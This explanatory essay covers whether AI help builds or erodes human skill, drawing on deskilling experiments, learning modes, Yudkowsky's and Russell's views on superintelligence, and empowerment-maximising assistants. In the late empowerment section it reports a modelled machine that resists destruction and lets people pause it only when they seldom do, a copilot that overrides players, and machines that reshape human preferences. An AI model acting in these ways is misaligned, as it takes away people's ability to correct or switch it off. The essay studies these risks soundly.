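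People can also learn to repeat an AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised making medical decisions with an AI that was usually right but always wrong about one type of case. When they later worked alone, they got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% among people who had practised without AI. The AI group made slightly fewer errors on the other cases, so an average score could easily have hidden the problem.

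How well people do with AI is a poor guide to how well they will do without it. In the logic puzzles studied in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who used AI did worse once they had to work alone, while those who never asked for it did better in the final round than in the one before. Learners may not notice the difference. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Turkish pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. The American undergraduates judged its effect more accurately, perhaps because it had helped them.

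### When should an assistant give a hint?

An AI assistant often can't tell from a question whether a full answer or a hint would be better. A pupil doing homework and a passenger curious about the journey might both ask how fast a train is going, but only the pupil needs to learn how to work it out.

Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that Claude should support the kinds of reliance people would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it, but this changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills. This approach is close to the view that recipients should control the terms of help, although it works less well for people who would benefit from practice but never mention it.

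Companies also offer separate modes for learning. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. All three lead people towards a solution with questions and hints. Microsoft (2025) likewise told teachers that education has different needs from industry, where people first used AI models mainly to get more done.

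A student who just wants the answer can switch such a mode off or ask a different chatbot. Most people in the second fractions experiment took answers when given the choice, so optional hints may mainly reach people who would have asked for them anyway. Liu and colleagues expect such tools to help only a little, and want companies to design assistants around what people can do without them.

Little evidence exists yet on how well the learning modes work. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey was similar, and pupils who used it did about as well on the exam as those with no AI. A trial that randomly gave students either Guided Learning or ordinary Gemini would show whether the hints themselves make a difference.

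Tests of AI assistants' ordinary behaviour suggest that they don't reliably encourage learning. HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 set of simulated requests, covers six ways an assistant can support people's control over their own lives, including encouraging them to learn. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between companies. Newer models may do better. The benchmark scores only what the assistant writes, so it can't show whether a person who read the reply could solve the next problem.

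## Could a superintelligence give help that builds human capacity?

A superintelligence could probably make people more able than they are today, but they would probably not catch up with it. Autonomy-oriented help between human groups is supposed to make the lower-status group more able and also let it catch up. Nobody can test this with a superintelligence yet, so the evidence consists of arguments, simulations and a small experiment in which people played a computer game with an AI copilot.

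### Help that leaves nothing to decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, discussed the problem in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He describes help as another agent steering a person's future in roughly the direction that the person is already trying to steer it. Human helpers can't steer very precisely, so they leave plenty for the recipient to decide. A far more intelligent helper might leave nothing. Yudkowsky saw two dangers:

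- The help is so strong that what people get no longer depends on what they choose.
- People believe the help is so reliable that they stop using their own strength.

To illustrate help that is too strong, he imagines an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. Although the gift is small, her work made no difference to the total if the AI would have made up any shortfall, however large. The table compares this AI with two others that give a fixed sum.

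| What the AI does | Her total if she works | Her total if she does nothing | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives $250 whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Gives $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The AI that gives a fixed $1,000,000 helps her most, yet her own work makes as much difference as it would with a fixed $250. She loses control of the outcome when the helper adjusts its help to reach a result it has already chosen, however large or small that help is. She also can't tell from the $250 which kind of AI gave it, because that depends on what the AI would have done if she had stayed in bed.

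Yudkowsky's example of relying too much on help is children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. They could still do things for themselves, but some never do much because they don't have to. A helper might try to prevent this by pretending it won't step in, then doing so when things go badly. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

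Yudkowsky's tentative solution is to help through general rules instead of case by case. When courts follow precedent, people can predict the law and plan around it. Gravity doesn't change to suit anyone's needs, so people building aeroplanes learn how it works and use it instead of praying for an exception. A superintelligence could similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to learn, and otherwise leave them alone. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written a few weeks earlier, Yudkowsky imagined that the superintelligence would then fade into the background and finally vanish when people no longer needed it.

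One reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that the rules people would want might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them. A rule that nobody may die of a treatable disease, for example, requires someone to diagnose and treat every patient. Yudkowsky thinks modern legal systems do badly by his standard, since no one can know all the regulations. Keeping the rules simple enough for people to learn would limit how much good the rules could do.

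### Would a good machine make us tie our own shoelaces?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also expects a well-designed machine to sometimes withhold help. He wants machines that have the sole purpose of satisfying human preferences and start out unsure what those preferences are. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he argues that in the long run people don't want to lose their abilities and depend on machines. A machine that understood this would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

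Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, because society would stop functioning if they didn't. Each generation has to start again. If machines ran everything, this practical need would disappear, and he thinks the grades, prizes and respect that reward learning might soon decay too. Trials of current AI raise the same worry on a small scale. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that people gave up more often after losing access to an AI that had helped them for a few minutes.

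The comparison with parents works well for things people can learn. A parent who refuses to tie a child's laces puts up with some slow mornings because the child will soon have the skill for life. The parent has to refuse only until the child learns, and knows roughly how long that takes from having learned the same skill.

People may be unable to learn some of what a superintelligence could do. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who look after ants. When a fungus spreads through the colonies, the humans can't explain infectious disease to the ants. Letting the ants struggle with the problem alone would teach them nothing. Similarly, if a superintelligence refused to do something that no human could learn to do, people would lose the help and gain no skill.

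How far the shoelace argument applies therefore depends on how large the gap is. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will understand each subject only slightly better than a talented person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people could follow its reasoning with effort and help. He doubts this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. But even if he is right, many of the abilities Russell wants to preserve are ones people already have, such as running a town or raising a child. A superintelligence would make these abilities less necessary without making them harder to learn.

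Yudkowsky points out another weakness in the comparison. Human parents can't predict or manipulate their children in fine detail, so even overprotective parents leave them some freedom. A superintelligence might be able to predict exactly which hint would lead the pupil with the train question to say "sixty". She would work out the answer and might well learn the method, but the result would be as certain as if the AI had told her, and she might have no more control over what she learned.

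### A helper that makes itself unnecessary

A more recent proposal generalizes Yudkowsky's idea of a superintelligence that vanishes. Under this proposal, a system aligned with human interests should aim to make itself unnecessary, and should step back once communities can settle their own conflicts and manage shared resources without it. The test is of institutions rather than individual virtue, so it is easier to check. For example, one could see whether a town can run its water supply for a year with the AI switched off.

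The goal of becoming no longer needed is plausible for things that people have managed before, but harder to apply to things that only the superintelligence can do. If it made a medicine that no human understood, patients would die when it left. It could try to teach people to make the medicine first, but if that failed, it would have to stay for as long as anyone had the disease. People might also need its protection against other AI systems. In such cases, the superintelligence might never stop being needed.

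The AI could instead withdraw from one field at a time. It might hand back local government after ten years and still supply medicines after a hundred. People would still depend on it for their health, which would give it a good deal of power over the local governments it no longer ran.

### More able but further behind

People can become more able while falling further behind an AI. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, where people score 10 and an AI scores 100. After ten years of excellent teaching, people have doubled their score to 20, but the AI has improved to 1,000, so the gap has grown from 90 points to 980.

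Between human groups, help that raises the lower-status group's ability also tends to narrow the gap, because both groups can learn the same things at roughly the same speed. If pupils at a struggling school learn the methods that pupils at a wealthy school already know, they will usually catch up at least partly. The status-relations model's prediction that autonomy-oriented help narrows the gap depends on this. With a superintelligence, the same help might raise human ability without narrowing the gap.

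Whether a gap between human and AI ability matters depends on what people need the ability for. Someone who wants to understand physics or play the violin gains just as much whether or not an AI does it better. But people who want to check an AI's work or overrule its decisions need to keep up with it to some extent. A growing gap could make checking and overruling harder even as people learned more every year.

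### Checking a proof and understanding it

Suppose an AI proves a famous mathematical conjecture. The proof is 10 million lines long, written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the computer finds no errors.

Someone who read one line of the formal proof per second for eight hours a day would take almost a year to finish it. Even then, they might not understand why the theorem is true.

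The computer's certificate gives mathematicians a full solution. They can rely on the theorem and on everything that follows from it, but the certificate doesn't teach them a method for the next problem. To learn one, they have to work through the proof or an explanation of its main ideas.

Suppose the AI proves a second conjecture, and experts work through the proof until they understand it. They could then explain it to students and try its ideas on other problems.

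In both cases the AI would have supplied a complete answer, but the cases would differ in what people did with it afterwards. A full solution can become a tool if people are able to understand it and take the trouble to study it. Mathematicians might eventually understand the first proof equally well. It is less clear that they would keep making the effort if AI produced a thousand important proofs a week.

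The second proof also shows how human ability can rise without the gap closing. The experts who studied it would know more than before, but they might still not find such proofs as quickly as the AI.

### Would people object to being looked after?

The status-relations model suggests that many people wouldn't object to a superintelligence giving them full solutions, though this is an inference from studies of human groups rather than a finding about AI. In the model, members of a lower-status group accept full solutions, and even ask for them, when they see the hierarchy as stable and legitimate. A superintelligence's lead could easily seem stable, because few people would expect to overtake it. It could also easily seem legitimate, because people might think it deserved its position if it was usually right and treated them well.

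If the inference is correct, people's contentment would not show that their standing was intact. They might be content because they had kept their abilities and their say in how things were run, or because they had accepted a lower rank in return for care, as in the exchange that Nadler and colleagues call social barter. A satisfaction survey could give the same result either way. Under the model, discontent would first appear as requests for training instead of finished answers, which would be easy to miss if most people were asking for answers.

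In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) warns that a machine designed to satisfy people's preferences might gradually change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda shape what people want so that they comply with those in power. People would then be content partly because the machine had changed what they wanted.

The inference could fail in several ways. People may not think of AI as an outgroup. If they do feel outranked, the change could be so recent that it seems neither stable nor fair, and the model would then predict that they refuse full solutions. People can also be happy with help because it is good, so their contentment isn't evidence of harm. To find out whether people had kept their standing, researchers would have to measure how well they perform without help and check whether they could still change or end the arrangement.

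### Holding the door or handing over the key

Computer scientists have tried to express the aim of leaving people in control as something a machine can calculate. They use the term empowerment for the influence a person's actions have over future states of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that an assistant be rewarded for increasing this quantity, so that it can help without guessing what the person wants. In their example, a robot could carry a person down a hallway full of heavy objects, or clear a path so that the person can walk.

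The empowerment of a person in situation *s* is

E(*s*) = max I(A; S | *s*), where I(A; S | *s*) = H(S | *s*) − H(S | A, *s*).

A is the series of actions the person takes, and S is the resulting state of the world. H measures uncertainty in bits. I is how much knowing the person's actions reduces our uncertainty about S, and "max" means we use the way of choosing actions that makes I largest. If each action has only one possible result, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach one state has 0 bits of empowerment, someone who can reach two has 1 bit, and someone who can reach four has 2 bits.

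Suppose a woman starts each day in a room whose door locks itself. A helper can open the door for her every morning, which is dependency-oriented help, or give her the key, which is autonomy-oriented help.

| Help | Rooms she can reach while the helper stays | Empowerment | Rooms she can reach after the helper has gone | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Holding the door open | 4 | 2 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
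| Handing over the key | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |

Both kinds of help give her exactly the same options while the helper stays, so a machine that maximises her empowerment on the assumption that it will stay rates them equally. Once the helper has gone, only the key still gives her those options. To make the machine favour autonomy-oriented help, its designers have to make it include a future in which it is absent when it calculates her empowerment.

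*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) suggests steering a machine toward help that builds human capacity by making it assume that it may stop working at any step. If there is a 10% chance that the helper won't come tomorrow, holding the door is worth 1.8 bits on average (90% of 2) and giving the person the key is worth 2, so the machine should hand over the key.

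However, skills are harder to hand over than keys. Suppose the woman must learn to pick the lock, and only half of those who take lessons succeed. The lessons are then worth only 1 bit on average, so the machine would hold the door instead unless it estimated that it was more likely to be absent than present. A very reliable superintelligence would therefore rarely have reason to teach, and people who trusted its help would have little reason to learn. To make it teach, its designers would have to make it assume a failure rate much higher than the real one, and somebody would have to decide how much higher.

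### What happened when researchers tried it

Du and colleagues first tested their idea on a grid in which heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. One kind of assistant tried to guess the person's destination from a shortlist of two. When the real destination wasn't on the list, the person reached it in only 55% of trials, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block on top of it. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment succeeded every time. But it took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for an assistant whose shortlist included the right destination.

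They then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with an AI copilot sharing the controls. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained to increase their control over the craft, compared with 17% with an ordinary copilot. The researchers used a rough substitute for empowerment, since the real quantity takes too long to compute. They measured landings only while a copilot was helping, so the study doesn't show whether anyone became a better pilot.

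Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested a robot in a situation much like the locked-room example. A locked door separated a simulated person from her goal, which the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This help is somewhere between holding the door and handing over the key. The person could then walk through that door unaided, but she still couldn't open a locked door herself and would have been stuck at the next one. Heitzig and Potham expect such machines to teach people useful skills as well, but they present this as an intuition rather than a result.

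A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) offers some general support. It shows that increasing a person's empowerment guarantees a minimum level of success at their goals, averaged over many possible goals. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach any state of the world, which rules out permanent loss of options. The theorem therefore doesn't cover people who become dependent on a helper and can never recover their old abilities.

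### How can a measure of empowerment go wrong?

A machine designed to keep people's options open may prevent them from acting on any of those options. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in Lunar Lander, the copilot overrode the players and hovered, sometimes preventing them from landing at all, because the weighting favored stability over landing.

More options can also leave people worse off, because people make mistakes when choosing among too many. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper therefore replaces the standard measure with one based on how reliably a person can reach many different goals. If a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one, the ideal number of options under their formula is about 19, whereas a machine using the standard measure would keep adding more.

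Their machine has worrying tendencies. It tends to prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose the power its help gives them. It usually lets people pause it, but not if they rely on it too much. In one simulation, the machine's help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and it kept the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. By their approximation, if the help added twice as much power, this limit would fall by about half. The more people depended on such a machine, the harder it would be for them to switch it off, so it would be the opposite of a helper that withdraws. The model is simple, but the same reasoning would apply to any machine that values human power and contributes a lot to it.

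Heitzig and Potham also warn that their machine could gain power faster than the people it serves. Even if it reported everything it found in its research, only the machine might be able to understand and use some of the findings. Sharing the results would then not be enough to keep people from falling further behind. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether the machine's faster gain is a problem if people gain power too.

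Help for one person can take options away from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that the manager's colleagues can't find one. The researchers simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to empower its user while a bystander pursued other goals. The bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. If some groups had superintelligent assistants and others didn't, autonomy-oriented help from AI could widen the gaps between human groups.

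### When would refusing to help be wrong?

People can die when a helper refuses to solve a problem. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and a superintelligence could either provide a vaccine now or spend five years teaching people to develop one. About 500,000 people would die during the teaching. Yudkowsky writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI found the cure, and he doesn't ask for a delay like this. As in emergencies between people, the AI could supply the vaccine at once and teach the science afterwards to those who wanted to learn it.

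A strict rule that a superintelligence may do only what people understand would prevent even this. In one of Conitzer's scenarios, humans may give ants information but may not act for them. In another, they may do only things that ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the colony. Neither approach stops the fungus, although the humans could have made an antifungal. Removing the limits has dangers too. Conitzer also imagines humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies and so start breeding anteaters to kill.

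Allowing cures but withholding other answers requires someone to decide which abilities people ought to keep. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence should work out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. He doesn't think programmers should build in their personal ideals, including his own ideal of a superintelligence that withdraws. That ideal is therefore a guess about what people would choose, and his method could give them a permanent caretaker if they turned out to want one. The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating him at the time, replied that a preference for such a procedure is still somebody's preference. He wrote that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war.

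Conitzer doubts that the question of what people would want always has an answer. In his example, humans set up a council to determine what ants would want if they understood physics, and its members can't agree. But this problem is less serious for ordinary skills, because people understand what it means to know how to cook or read a contract and can say whether they want to learn.

People's preferences may change as they age, however. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person's preferences as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035. A student who wants the answer tonight may later wish that she had learned the method. Russell's machine refuses to tie people's shoelaces because of what they want in the long run, so it has to act on a prediction of what they will want instead of what they are asking for now.

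To an adult, this refusal can look like paternalism. Parents may overrule a five-year-old, but a person who has tied his own shoes for 60 years and now has arthritis doesn't need a lesson in tying them. Refusal is easier to defend if the recipient has agreed to it. Someone learning Spanish could tell an AI to stop translating menus, and cancel the instruction when she was tired. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, suggests that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in their relationships.

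Individual consent doesn't solve the whole problem, because a society may need some people who can practise medicine without AI even if no student would choose the extra years of training. Governments already require doctors and pilots to learn more than they need on a typical day. They could also require a few thousand people in each important field to learn to work without AI, and let everyone else use full solutions. The rest of the population would then depend on these experts as well as on the AI, much as patients already depend on doctors.

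Competition could defeat all of these arrangements, because a company whose AI gave only hints would probably lose customers to one whose AI gave answers. Russell imagines that machines might "volunteer to stand back" so that people have to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, and he expects people to be tempted to build machines that are slightly more helpful and slightly less concerned about human vigour. Each step would seem harmless. *Who's in Charge?* warns that companies that train assistants to satisfy users in the short term may unintentionally train them to undermine people's long-term empowerment.

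Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this competition because he imagines one superintelligence powerful enough to set the rules for everyone. But people who disliked its rules would have no other helper to turn to. If many systems compete, people can switch between them, but governments would have to agree on limits and enforce them. Russell is not optimistic about enforcement, since the world has failed to stop people from spreading malicious software. A rule about hints would be even harder to enforce, because most of the people breaking it would be getting what they had asked for.
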